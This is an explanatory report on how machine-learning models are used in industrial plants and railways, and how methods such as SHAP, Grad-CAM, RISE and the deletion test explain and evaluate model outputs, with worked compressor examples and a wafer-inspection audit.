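# Explainability and reliability of machine learning in high-stakes industrial use

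## How industry uses machine learning, and the two doubts about it

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples. Engineers collect records of past cases, and a training program adjusts the numbers inside a mathematical model until its outputs match those records. The model is then used on new cases. Factories, process plants, power networks and railways use such models to detect failing machines, inspect equipment, forecast demand and search technical documents. Much of this work involves operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. A wrong output there can stop a production line, wreck a machine or, in some cases, endanger people.

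The people who use these models often cannot tell why a model gave a particular output, and they often do not know how frequently it will be wrong in their own plant. They tend to express both doubts as "can we trust it?", which hides that the two call for different evidence.

### From written rules to trained models

Much industrial automation does not use machine learning. A programmable logic controller is a small, rugged computer that switches motors and valves. It runs instructions that an engineer wrote, often in ladder logic, a notation that resembles a wiring diagram. One instruction might stop a motor when its temperature stays above 120 degrees for five seconds. The limit may be a poor choice, but anyone who asks why the motor stopped can find the instruction and dispute the limit.

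Training sets how a model calculates its output from past data, so nobody has to write the rule by hand. At a gas plant, for example, sensors record the vibration and temperature of a compressor, a machine that squeezes gas to push it down a pipeline. A model turns the latest readings into a failure-risk score between 0 and 1, which a planner uses to schedule maintenance. If the score is above 0.7, say, a crew opens the machine within the week; otherwise the compressor keeps running. To build the model, engineers gather several years of readings and mark the periods shortly before a breakdown. The training program starts with arbitrary numbers in the model, calculates a score for each past period, and measures how far the scores are from what happened. It then adjusts each number slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the process many thousands of times.

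In the simplest case the result fits on one line:

risk score = S(a × vibration + b × temperature + c)

Here S is a fixed curve that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training sets only a, b and c. If the two readings are on comparable scales, and a is large while b is close to zero, an engineer can see that the score depends almost entirely on vibration. Such a model is interpretable, meaning that a person can follow its whole computation.

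A neural network feeds the readings into many sums of this kind at once, then feeds the results into further sums. A network with sixteen inputs and two layers of 64 sums each, tiny by current standards, holds 5,313 adjustable numbers. Its designers can print every one of them and still be unable to state the rule. No single number stands for a worn bearing, and the effect of an extra ten degrees on the score depends on all the other readings. Engineers call such a model a black box because people can observe its outputs but cannot readily follow how it reaches them. A supplier who withholds the details adds a separate obstacle. *AI on the fast track*, an article from Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, cites research finding that as a system grows more capable and complex, its users understand its limits less and monitor it less reliably.

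A temperature limit is much easier to read than a machine-learning model, but it can mistake a change in operation for damage. *Unsupervised and explainable authorization of change point in multivariate industrial data* (Witulska, Barszcz and colleagues, 2026) describes a compressor at an oil and gas company where simple limits are the basic tool for detecting damage. The company measures so many quantities that its experts often cannot keep up with the data. The limits are hard to set because the machine's operation keeps changing, and a shift in the readings reflects a new operating state much more often than early damage. The paper also cites a review of more than 60 patents and research papers on rotating machinery, which traced most false alarms to fixed limits that people had set by hand. A model that takes many readings together can, in principle, tell a heavy load from a failing part,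 though a given model may not.

### Where the models run

Engineers commonly sort a plant's computers into the levels of the Purdue model, which run from the machinery up to the business network. The placements below follow *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with US and foreign partner agencies.

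| Purdue level | What sits there | Typical use of machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, and the actuators that move valves and switches | Supplies data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | Controllers that regulate one process or line | A small pre-trained model flags unusual readings on the spot |
| 2: local supervision | Control-room systems for one process or line | Early warning of equipment trouble |
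| 3: site-wide supervision | Plant-wide systems, including the historian, a database of past readings | Predictive maintenance, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and company-wide systems | Language-model assistants, planning, analysis of exported plant data |

The compressor model belongs at level 3. It uses data from the historian and supports predictive maintenance, which means servicing a machine when data suggest it will soon fail, rather than at fixed intervals. Visual inspection is harder to assign to a single level. A camera that rejects faulty parts on a line works at level 1 or 2, while software that sorts drone photographs can run on an office computer with no connection to the controls.

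Predictive models dominate levels 0 to 3, according to CISA, and large language models, which produce text in response to a written request, are used mostly on the business side. Their designers usually build in some randomness, so the same request can produce different answers, which would be unacceptable in a production-line controller.

The Norwegian energy company Equinor (2026) describes one of the larger systems now in use. It monitors more than 700 rotating machines across all of Equinor's facilities, using 24,000 sensors, to predict failures and maintenance needs. Equinor puts the value at $120 million since 2020 and says it relies primarily on "traditional" machine learning for its operational data. Because the company runs the system and does not sell it, the statement is decent evidence that the system is in use. It is much weaker evidence of how accurate the predictions are, since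 it contains no count of missed failures or false alarms.

Power companies use similar tools, though nobody seems to have a full list. In September 2026 Utility Dive, a trade publication, reported that New York's Public Service Commission had ordered utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses. The commission said the extent of AI in the state's utility operations "remains unclear". Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, told the publication that it uses AI to strengthen inspections and to identify equipment problems before they affect customers. The New York Power Authority has used AI on drone data to manage vegetation.

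The best-known industrial use of a language model is probably at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant in California. The Markup's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is being used* (2025) describes an assistant there called Neutron Enterprise, from the startup Atomic Canyon. At least at the time of the report, it helped workers navigate millions of pages of technical reports and regulations and did not run the reactor.

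### Advising, controlling and protecting

The Purdue level locates a model. How much harm its errors can do depends more on its role.

When a model is advisory, a person reviews its output and makes the decision. The compressor score and the assistant at Diablo Canyon are both used this way. A wrong score may lead to an unnecessary inspection or let a fault grow, but the planner at least has a chance to disagree with it.

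A model that controls equipment acts directly, for instance by changing a compressor's speed, which leaves people less time to step in. CISA urges caution because a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

The stakes are highest for safety functions, which bring equipment to a safe state or keep it there. One example is an emergency trip that shuts down a compressor when the pressure becomes dangerous. Such a function may sit idle for years, and there may be no backup if it fails when it is needed.

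Safety engineers grade how closely a model is involved in safety functions. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) uses a scheme with six usage levels. At level A1, AI makes automated decisions inside a safety system. At level D, it is not part of a safety function and cannot affect one, because designers have sufficiently separated the two and controlled the AI's behaviour. The paper's model predicts how hydrogen spreads in an enclosed space, to help operators better understand their surroundings. Its designers kept it independent of the safety function so that a fault in the model's monitoring does not affect the system's protection.

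Porto's metro shows how much such a separation can matter. Each train has a unit that produces compressed air for the suspension and other systems, and *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (2023) lists this unit among the equipment that most often leads to cancelled trips. Researchers have tested several failure-prediction methods on recordings from the unit. The driver's panel has its own failure warning. *Interpretable Rules for Online Failure Prediction* (2025) reports that an air leak on 4 June 2022 began at 10:19 and the panel warning came on at 11:26. A learned model could be useful in those 67 minutes, and if it missed the leak, the driver would still get the warning.

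Without the panel warning, the same model with the same error rate would be much riskier to use. The model's role therefore depends on the arrangements around it as well as on its design, and it can change even if nobody changes the software. If a plant drops its routine compressor inspections after a good year with the risk score, the model is still advisory on paper, but the plant no longer has the inspections that would have caught the model's mistakes.

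### Two ways of being wrong

A false positive is an alarm when nothing is wrong, and a false negative is a missing alarm when something is. With the compressor, a false positive means a crew opens a healthy machine, and a false negative means a worn bearing runs until it breaks. Witulska and colleagues similarly write that false positives lead to unnecessary inspections and hours of investigation, while false negatives delay the response to a developing failure.

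The plant can trade one error for the other. If the planner lowers the limit from 0.7 to 0.5, the crew will catch more failing machines but also open more healthy ones. Raising the limit does the reverse. In practice, scores rarely separate healthy from failing machines perfectly, so there is usually no limit that removes both errors, and the sensible setting depends on how serious each error is.

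Failures are also rare, which makes the usual way of reporting accuracy close to useless. *An Explainable Machine Learning Framework for Railway Predictive Maintenance using Data Streams* (2025) lists three faults in the Porto air unit between January and June 2022: two air leaks and an oil leak, which lasted about 71 hours in total. A model that never raised an alarm would have missed all three faults but still been right for more than 98 percent of that period.

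Even when a model rarely flags healthy machines, most of its alarms can be false if few machines are failing. If a model wrongly flags each healthy machine on 1 percent of days, a fleet of 700 machines, the size of Equinor's, will produce about seven false alarms a day. If one machine a day is starting to fail and the model catches it, about seven of the eight alarms are false. These rates are invented, but a planner who doesn't know a real system's rates can't tell how likely an alarm is to be correct.

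### Why this, and how often

If the compressor's score jumps overnight from 0.2 to 0.8, the planner will want to know why the model gave that score. She needs to find out which readings drove the change, whether the crew should start with the bearings or the valves, and whether a loose sensor could account for the whole increase. She also has reason to ask how often the model will be wrong here, so she needs to know how many similar scores, on this machine and under this load, came before a real fault.

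Resolving doubts about a model's explainability does little to resolve doubts about its reliability, and vice versa. If an engineer learns that vibration at one bearing pushed the score up, she still does not know whether such a rise means trouble half the time or one time in fifty. Knowing that nine in ten such warnings have proved right would not show the crew where to look or whether today's warning is a false one. CISA also lists explainability and reliability as separate risks. It describes the first as difficulty diagnosing errors and auditing a system, and the second as the possibility that AI is not dependable enough to make critical decisions by itself.

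The second question is about reliability at a particular site. Engineers define reliability as the probability of working without failure under stated conditions, and a supplier's tests are run under the supplier's conditions. The gas plant may run its compressor harder or mount the sensors differently. Conditions also change after installation. Havtil's 2025 interview *Weak risk management of AI in high-hazard industry* warns that models can gradually lose accuracy as the world and the data behind them change.

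On present evidence, many operators could not adequately explain an AI system's actions or say how often its models fail. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026), an expert says most utilities would be unable to reconstruct what information an AI system used, what action followed and why. Havtil had received no reports of AI incidents by the time of its 2025 interview, but it did not find this reassuring. Nobody had yet developed criteria for reporting such incidents, and Havtil had seen no systematic reporting within companies either, so the lack of reports does not show how often the models fail.

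## What counts as an explanation of a model's decision

A planner who asks why a compressor's risk score jumped might get a list of the readings that raised it, the supplier's design documents, or a mechanic's account of a worn bearing. All three can be useful, but only the list of readings explains the model's decision.

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), written for NIST, the US standards institute, defines an explanation as the evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or process. The definition is deliberately broad, so an account can count as an explanation even if it is wrong. The technical specification on explainability from ISO (2025), the international standards body, is more specific. It says an explanation can express a rationale, which identifies what affected the model's decision, or a justification,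 which is information sufficient to reach the decision, whether or not the model used it. For example, "This compressor is two years overdue for service" might justify an inspection even if the model has no input for service dates. Because ISO counts both as explanations, a maintenance planner needs to know which one the system is providing.

### Interpretability, transparency and physical causes

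Interpretability is a property of the model, whereas an explanation is an account that someone gives of it. ISO, however, does not distinguish explainability from interpretability. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), now under revision, links explainability to how a system made a decision, and interpretability to why it did so and what the decision means to the user. Two suppliers can therefore use the same word for different things.

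Transparency is openness about how a system's makers built it and how it runs. ISO's examples of the relevant information include design choices, performance and known limitations. The planner might have all of this from a supplier and still not know why the score jumped. She could also get a useful explanation of one score from a supplier that keeps its model secret, since some methods need only the model's inputs and outputs.

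Explaining why a model gave a machine a high fault score is different from explaining what caused the fault. A high vibration reading may have raised the score, while the fault itself may have begun when the lubrication failed, the bearing wore and the shaft began to shake. If the sensor's bracket has worked loose, the vibration reading still explains the score, but there may be nothing wrong with the bearing. *Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes* (2025) uses separate tools for the two explanations. It measures how much each reading contributes to the model's predictions, then uses other algorithms to draw a graph of how a fault spreads through the process. Those algorithms infer the graph from data, so plant engineers would still have to check it against the equipment.

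### Models people can follow, and explanations added later

A short decision tree is an interpretable model. One for the compressor might give a warning only if vibration and temperature are each above a set limit. Anyone can find out why it gave a warning by following the two comparisons. Lundberg and Lee (2017) point out in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself.

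Equations can also serve as explanations. *Explainable AI* (Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo, 2026) describes SINDy, an algorithm that searches a library of candidate terms for the fewest needed to describe how a system changes over time. An engineer can read the resulting equation and compare it with known physics.

A model from a simple family is not necessarily interpretable. For example, a person cannot hold a decision tree with ten thousand branches in mind. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) advises checking any claim that a model is "inherently interpretable". *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that high-stakes decisions should rely on interpretable models in the first place.

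Many industrial models are black boxes, so their users depend on post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model is trained. A global explanation describes how the model behaves in general, and a local one describes how it reached a single output. A planner who asks why the model's output jumped last night needs a local explanation. Many local methods produce an attribution, which gives each input a number for its contribution to the output.

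### Dividing a score among the inputs

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work among the people who did it. SHAP applies this rule to divide the rise in a model's score among the inputs.

Suppose the compressor model has two inputs, and the baseline for each is its normal reading. With both at baseline the score is 0.10. With only vibration changed to last night's value it is 0.40, with only temperature changed it is 0.20, and with both changed it is 0.90. How much of the rise belongs to vibration depends on the order of the changes. If vibration changes first, it adds 0.30. If temperature has already changed, vibration adds 0.70. The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

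φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

In this formula φᵢ is the contribution of input i, and F is the set of all inputs. The sum runs over every set S of inputs that does not contain i, including the empty set. The vertical bars count the inputs in a set, and f(S) is the score when only the inputs in S have their new values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S change before i does. With two inputs it is always one half:

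vibration = ½ × (0.40 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.50

temperature = ½ × (0.20 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.30

The two contributions add up to 0.80, the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.90. Lundberg and Lee show that only this way of dividing a score meets three conditions. The contributions must add up to the model's output, and an absent input must receive zero. If the model changes so that an input matters at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, that input's contribution must not fall.

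The theorem assumes that someone has already defined what it means for an input to be absent. Most models cannot run with a reading missing, so SHAP typically fills the gap with values from past data and averages the resulting scores. Different replacement values can give different contributions. The number of input combinations also doubles with each extra input, reaching 65,536 for a single score with sixteen inputs, so the software usually estimates the contributions from a sample of combinations.

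Even exactly calculated contributions do not show whether a model's inputs interact. In the first model, high vibration alone adds 0.30 to the baseline score of 0.10, and high temperature alone adds 0.10. Another 0.40 appears only when both are high, and the formula splits it equally between them, giving contributions of 0.50 and 0.30. In a second model with the same baseline, high vibration adds 0.50 and high temperature adds 0.30, whether or not the other is high. The contributions are the same, although these inputs do not interact. Both models give 0.90 when both readings are high, but if the temperature returned to normal, the first model's score would fall to 0.40 and the second's to 0.60.

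The numbers also don't show whether the bearing is failing. Vibration's 0.50 is part of a score, not the probability of a bearing fault or a measure of damage, and a heavy load might have raised both readings. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues in SHAP's documentation, warns against using such results to decide what to change in the real world.

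The calculation also cannot show whether the score of 0.90 is right. If the crew opened the compressor and found it healthy, vibration's contribution would still be 0.50. Phillips and colleagues therefore treat the accuracy of an explanation separately from the accuracy of a decision.

### Heatmaps from inside a network

A list of every pixel's contribution to the output would be too long to read, so methods for images usually produce a heatmap, which colours the regions that mattered to the output. Suppose a camera inspects metal castings and a neural network gives each photograph a crack score. The heatmap would colour the regions of the photograph that mattered to that score.

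*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method of the same name that uses the network's internal calculations. An image network computes a stack of small grids called feature maps, each with high values where some visual pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the maps from a late layer and calculates, for each value in them, how much the crack score would change if that value rose slightly. These rates of change are called gradients, and their average over a map becomes that map's weight. The method then multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together cell by cell, and replaces any negative total with zero.

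For example, one map might have high values at thin dark lines and a weight of 2, while another has high values on smooth metal and a weight of −1. A cell with 0.8 in the first map and 0.1 in the second gets 2 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 1.5, so it shows up strongly. A cell with 0 in the first and 0.9 in the second gets −0.9, which is set to zero, so the heatmap leaves out evidence against a crack.

The heatmap is also coarse. In two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, the grid has 14 by 14 cells, which software stretches over the whole photograph. They note that their heatmap can locate a cat but doesn't make clear why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular. Similarly, a red patch on the heatmap of a casting could mean a crack, or a scratch or reflection in the same place.

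In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) pass the output score back through the network one layer at a time, without losing any of it. In their basic rule, each unit divides its share among the units that fed it, in proportion to what each one supplied.

Suppose the compressor model's score is 0.90, and two units in the middle of the network supplied two thirds and one third of the final sum. Their shares of the score are then 0.60 and 0.30. If three quarters of the first unit's sum came from vibration and the rest from temperature, its 0.60 splits into 0.45 for vibration and 0.15 for temperature. If one third of the second unit's sum came from vibration, its 0.30 splits into 0.10 and 0.20. Vibration ends up with 0.55 and temperature with 0.35, and the total is still 0.90. For a photograph,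 the same procedure divides the score among individual pixels.

Bach and colleagues caution that an explanation is not meaningful just because the inputs' shares add up to the score, since many ways of dividing the score meet that condition. One of their examples divides the score according to the size of each input's effect and ignores the direction. Under that rule, if a cool bearing had pulled the risk score down, the explanation would list its temperature as a reason for the high score. The basic rule avoids this by giving a negative share to any input that lowered the score.

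### Covering parts of the image

Grad-CAM and relevance propagation both need access to the network's internals, which a supplier may refuse to give. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) describes a method that requires only submitting images to the network and reading its scores.

RISE makes a small grid and switches each cell on or off at random. It enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph, blurring the edges between cells, and shifts it by a random amount. The result is a mask that darkens some parts of the photograph and keeps others. RISE runs the model on the masked photograph, records the score, and repeats the process with many different masks. The importance of a pixel is the average score over the masks that kept it:

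importance of a pixel = average of f(photograph × mask), over masks that keep the pixel

If the masks that keep a crack visible give an average score of 0.7, and those that keep an empty corner visible give 0.4, the crack counts as more important. The corner's score is above zero because many of the masks that keep it also keep the crack, so only the differences between regions are informative. RISE uses coarse, soft-edged masks because scattered changes to single pixels can change a network's score drastically, and because there are far too many possible pixel-by-pixel masks to sample well.

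Petsiuk and colleagues applied RISE to a photograph of several sheep in which a widely used network had also detected a cow. The heatmap for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. They suggest that the training data may have contained too few black sheep, which a developer could check.

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) treats SHAP, RISE and similar methods as variations on one procedure of removing part of the input and seeing how the output changes. The methods differ in what they replace the removed part with and in how they summarise the results.

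### What would have changed the outcome

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision. The planner sends a crew when the score is above 0.7. If vibration had been normal last night, the score would have been 0.20, and if temperature had been normal, it would have been 0.40. Either change would have cancelled the inspection, even though SHAP gives vibration a much larger share of the score.

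*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) shows that the explanation of a failure depends on whether an engineer wants to reproduce the failure or prevent it. A sufficient explanation is a smallest set of elements that still produces the failure when everything else is removed. A necessary explanation is a smallest set whose removal from the original situation prevents the failure.

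Their example is a simulated car whose neural network steers it into obstacle 6 on a cluttered track. The car crashes in the same way with only obstacles 3, 5 and 6 on the track, so those three are a sufficient explanation. But removing obstacle 3 from the full track does not prevent the crash, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also enough to cause it. Removing both 1 and 3 does prevent it, so together they form a necessary explanation. Removing obstacle 6 would also work, but would explain little about why the car steered that way. An engineer who had found only the first set might have removed obstacle 3 and considered the problem solved.

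For the compressor, only the two readings together are a sufficient explanation of the inspection, because neither alone brings the score to the limit of 0.7. Each reading is a necessary explanation by itself, because returning it to normal brings the score below the limit.

Checking every possible set of obstacles soon takes too many simulations, so Yaacov and colleagues test random groups. Their algorithm removes each group, reruns the simulation, and records whether the crash still happens. It then gives each obstacle a responsibility score of one divided by the size of the smallest group containing it whose removal prevents the crash. In the example, obstacles 1 and 3 each score one half. The algorithm removes the highest-scoring obstacles first until the crash no longer happens, then puts back any that made no difference.

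The method for finding necessary explanations was tested on two driving simulators with 15 to 19 obstacles. It needed fewer runs than an exhaustive search in every setting, though the saving ranged from large (447 runs down to 97) to slight (340 down to 324). The explanations were also used to look for a similar track on which the car would not crash. In the simpler simulator, random changes found such a track just as often, but the tracks found through the explanations were almost always closer to the original. In the more demanding simulator, using the explanations also succeeded more often than random changes did.

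Applying this to a plant would be harder because the method requires a simulator that can replay the failure and assumes that engineers can remove each element without disturbing the others. A worn bearing may heat up as it shakes, so temperature and vibration do not vary independently. An engineer can still change one number at the model's input, as in the compressor example, but that shows her only how the model responds. To learn what would have prevented the fault, she would need a simulation of the compressor or a test on the real machine. The obstacles are also either present or absent, whereas pressure and temperature vary continuously. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to continuous inputs.

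### Faithful or merely convincing

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how well it matches what actually drove the model's output, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to a person. People often confuse the two when they judge an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg regard faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out.

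Petsiuk and colleagues give an example in which an explanation is faithful to the model but looks wrong to people. Suppose a model correctly labels a photograph of a car driving on a road, but mainly because of the road. A heatmap that highlights the road is faithful, though most people would think it was wrong, while one that highlights the car looks right but is unfaithful. Under one common test, a heatmap is correct if its strongest point falls inside a box that people have drawn around the object, so the unfaithful heatmap would score better.

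An engineer who saw only the convincing heatmap would expect the model to recognise a car parked in a field. The faithful heatmap would have given her a reason to doubt that. She cannot tell which heatmap is faithful by looking, because she would already need to know how the model reached its answer. She could learn more by covering the road and running the model again, since the result could show that the convincing heatmap is wrong.

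## Why explanations are hard to verify

Covering part of a photograph and running the model again can show that a heatmap is wrong, but showing that an explanation is right is much harder. Evaluators have to choose a standard, and different standards often lead to different verdicts on the same explanation.

### No answer key

When a compressor's risk score is wrong, the crew usually finds out by opening the machine and checking whether the bearing is worn. Nobody can inspect the model in the same way to confirm that vibration contributed 0.50 to the score.

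People often rely on their own judgement to verify an explanation, for example by checking a heatmap against a hand-drawn box. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, classes such comparisons as tests of plausibility, because the box records what a person finds relevant. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) likewise separates the features that determine the right answer from the features that influence a particular model's output. It cites a survey that counted more than 400 measures of explanation quality, which suggests that none of them is definitive.

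Researchers can avoid the problem by building test cases with known answers. One such collection, FunnyBirds, contains computer-drawn birds made of separate parts. To measure how much the wings mattered to a network's score, researchers remove them, draw in the background behind them, and record how far the score falls. The training pictures include birds with missing parts, so a wingless bird is not an unusual input. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended this approach to silhouettes, time series and tables of numbers. They tested nine widely used explanation methods, including SHAP and RISE, and found significant limitations.

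*XAI-Units* (2025) pairs artificial data with models that its developers wrote by hand, so they know the rule each model follows. Knowing how the data was generated does not reveal how a trained model uses it, because two equally accurate models can use different inputs.

Even then, someone has to define importance. In the compressor example, returning only vibration to normal lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.20, a fall of 0.70, while returning only temperature to normal lowers it to 0.40, a fall of 0.50. SHAP assigns 0.50 to vibration and 0.30 to temperature. All four values are correct, but a test that defines importance as the fall after returning one reading to normal would mark SHAP down for measuring something else. For tables of numbers, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define an input's true importance as the change in output when that input drops by one step out of a hundred. A poor result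 on that test is a good reason not to use a method to predict the effect of small changes, but it is weaker evidence that the method fails to measure what it was designed to measure.

An engineer at a plant can test an explanation tool with little effort by writing a small rule, such as an alarm when vibration and temperature are both high, adding a few irrelevant inputs, and seeing whether the tool picks out the right two. If it fails on a rule she wrote herself, she has little reason to rely on it for a neural network. She still has to check it on the network even if it passes.

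### The deletion test

Since the correct explanation of a real model's output is usually unknown, researchers commonly use the deletion test, which Petsiuk and colleagues applied to the heatmap method RISE. The test blanks out an image's pixels in order, starting with those ranked highest in the heatmap, and records the model's score after each step. If the score depends on the highlighted pixels, it should fall quickly.

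Suppose a network gives a photograph of a casting a crack score of 0.9. An engineer blanks out the pixels a quarter at a time, starting with those ranked highest by heatmap A, and the score falls to 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. When she uses heatmap B's ranking instead, it falls to 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. She plots the score against the fraction of pixels removed for each heatmap. The area under the curve, called the Deletion AUC, is about 0.23 for A and 0.55 for B. A smaller area is better, so A does better on this test. The insertion test adds pixels to a blank image, starting with the highest-ranked, and a larger area is better.

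This test is weak because blanking out parts of a photograph of a casting with black patches produces an image unlike anything in the training data. The score may fall because the crack is gone or because the network responds erratically to unfamiliar images, and there is no way to determine which from the test alone.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran the deletion test on more than 15 explanation methods, using over 2,000 photographs and fills such as black, an average colour and random noise. The ranking of the methods changed with the fill. Rankings from the insertion test were steadier, but about 80 percent of the insertion score came from pictures far from the training data, because the test starts with a blank image. The steadier rankings may therefore show only that some methods restore an ordinary-looking picture sooner than others.

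The problem arises even for a model that is a simple weighted sum of its inputs. Replacing an input with zero removes its weight times its value from the score. Adding random noise to the input changes the score by the weight times the noise, whatever the input's value was. Picard and colleagues prove that, for the same model, the explanation method that ranks best when inputs are set to zero differs from the one that ranks best when noise is added.

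Software that paints in a realistic background does not solve the problem. Picard and colleagues describe a model that recognises a husky by the snow behind it. A faithful heatmap would rank the snow first, but the software would replace the snow with more snow, so the model's score would hardly change and the heatmap would fail the test. None of the existing fills they tried both removed the information and kept the picture close to the training data. They propose computing a separate fill for each model, designed to leave the network's second-to-last layer at zero. This fill gave a better compromise between the two aims in their experiments, but computing it requires access to the network's internals.

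The deletion test also covers only the link between inputs and output. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that a good score does not constrain the calculations in between. This limitation matters more to an engineer who wants to know how the network works than to a planner who wants to know which readings to check.

### An audit of wafer inspection

In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) applied the deletion test to networks that classify wafer maps from semiconductor manufacturing. A wafer is a silicon disc that holds many chips, and a wafer map shows which of them failed testing. Failures can form patterns such as a ring, a scratch or a cluster at the centre. The audit used a public dataset of 172,950 labelled maps in nine classes, with about 85 percent of the maps showing no defect pattern. Jia and colleagues kept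 all wafers from the same production lot on the same side of the data split, so that near-copies of training maps in the test set could not inflate the networks' scores.

They trained each of four image networks three times. ResNet18 (with an added attention module) and DenseNet121 are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. ViT-Tiny and Swin-Tiny are transformers, which calculate how strongly patches of an image should influence one another. ViT-Tiny does this across the whole image, while Swin-Tiny does it within small windows and builds increasingly coarse maps.

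The heatmaps for ViT-Tiny came from Attention Rollout, which combines the network's attention weights across its layers. The other three networks used Grad-CAM. Jia and colleagues then set pixels to zero in 20 steps on 594 test maps for each kind of network.

| Network and its usual heatmap | Balanced accuracy | Usual heatmap, zero fill | Random pixel order, zero fill | RISE, zero fill | Usual heatmap, blur fill |
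|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, Attention Rollout | 0.799 | 0.211 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.822 | 0.432 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.901 | 0.495 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.901 | 0.525 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |

Balanced accuracy is the average accuracy across the nine classes. The other columns give the Deletion AUC, where lower is better. The accuracy figures and the first Deletion AUC column are averages over three training runs, and the remaining columns come from one run of each network.

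The heatmaps of the two most accurate networks did no better than a random ordering of the pixels. ResNet18's heatmaps showed nearly the same blob in the upper left corner of every wafer, whatever the defect. An inspector could easily miss this, because software usually draws the heatmap over the wafer, and the wafer's own pattern shows through.

RISE brought the Deletion AUC down to about 0.1 for all four networks, so the networks did depend on identifiable groups of pixels that Grad-CAM had failed to find. When Jia and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to ViT-Tiny, the result was 0.492, which also suggests that the method was at fault rather than the network. They considered whether ViT-Tiny did well only because a less accurate network might rely on fewer pixels, but its lead remained on the 140 maps that all four networks classified correctly.

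RISE may have had an advantage in this test because the test closely resembles its method. RISE finds important pixels by darkening parts of an image, and zero-filling also darkens them.

ViT-Tiny dropped from first place to third and ResNet18 rose from third to first when blurring replaced zeros. Jia and colleagues argue that zero is the more natural fill because it already represents the area outside the wafer, while blurring can leave traces of a small cluster of failed chips. Their argument is reasonable, but they also accept that zeros in the middle of a wafer can create patterns that no real wafer has.

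The ranking did not hold for another inspection task either. The networks had to sort photographs of 15 kinds of objects and materials into good and defective. Among the usual heatmaps, ResNet18's Grad-CAM had the best Deletion AUC (0.413) and ViT-Tiny's Attention Rollout had the worst (0.770). RISE ranged from 0.656 to 0.938, and was worse than Grad-CAM for all three networks that used it. Yet ViT-Tiny's heatmaps overlapped most with the defects people had marked. This part of the audit is weaker evidence because it used one training run per network, but it is reason enough for a buyer not to apply the wafer ranking to castings.

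Jia and colleagues recommend reporting the fill along with the result, and comparing each heatmap with RISE and with a random order. The random comparison is probably the most useful in a plant, because an inspector has no reason to look at the areas a heatmap highlights if it can't beat a random order under a fill that suits the images. A heatmap that beats a random order under one fill may not under another, which is why *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses two.

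### Compared with what?

SHAP also has to replace readings with baseline values. The earlier calculation used the compressor's normal readings and gave vibration 0.50 and temperature 0.30. A planner might reasonably use the usual full-load readings instead, since the machine was running under heavy load last night.

The model and last night's readings stay the same, so the final score is still 0.90. With both inputs at their full-load baseline, the score is 0.30. With only vibration changed to last night's value it is 0.80, and with only temperature changed it is 0.35. The contributions are now:

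vibration = ½ × (0.80 − 0.30) + ½ × (0.90 − 0.35) = 0.525

temperature = ½ × (0.35 − 0.30) + ½ × (0.90 − 0.80) = 0.075

The new figures add up to 0.60, the rise from 0.30 to 0.90, but temperature's share of it has dropped from more than a third to an eighth. A mechanic might check the cooling system after seeing the original figures, but would probably go straight to the bearing after seeing the new ones.

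Both calculations are correct. One explains why the score is higher than in normal running, and the other explains why it is higher than usual for a compressor at full load. Compressors usually run hotter at full load, so temperature explains less of the second difference. The practical remedy is to choose a baseline that matches the comparison the planner has in mind and print it beside the result.

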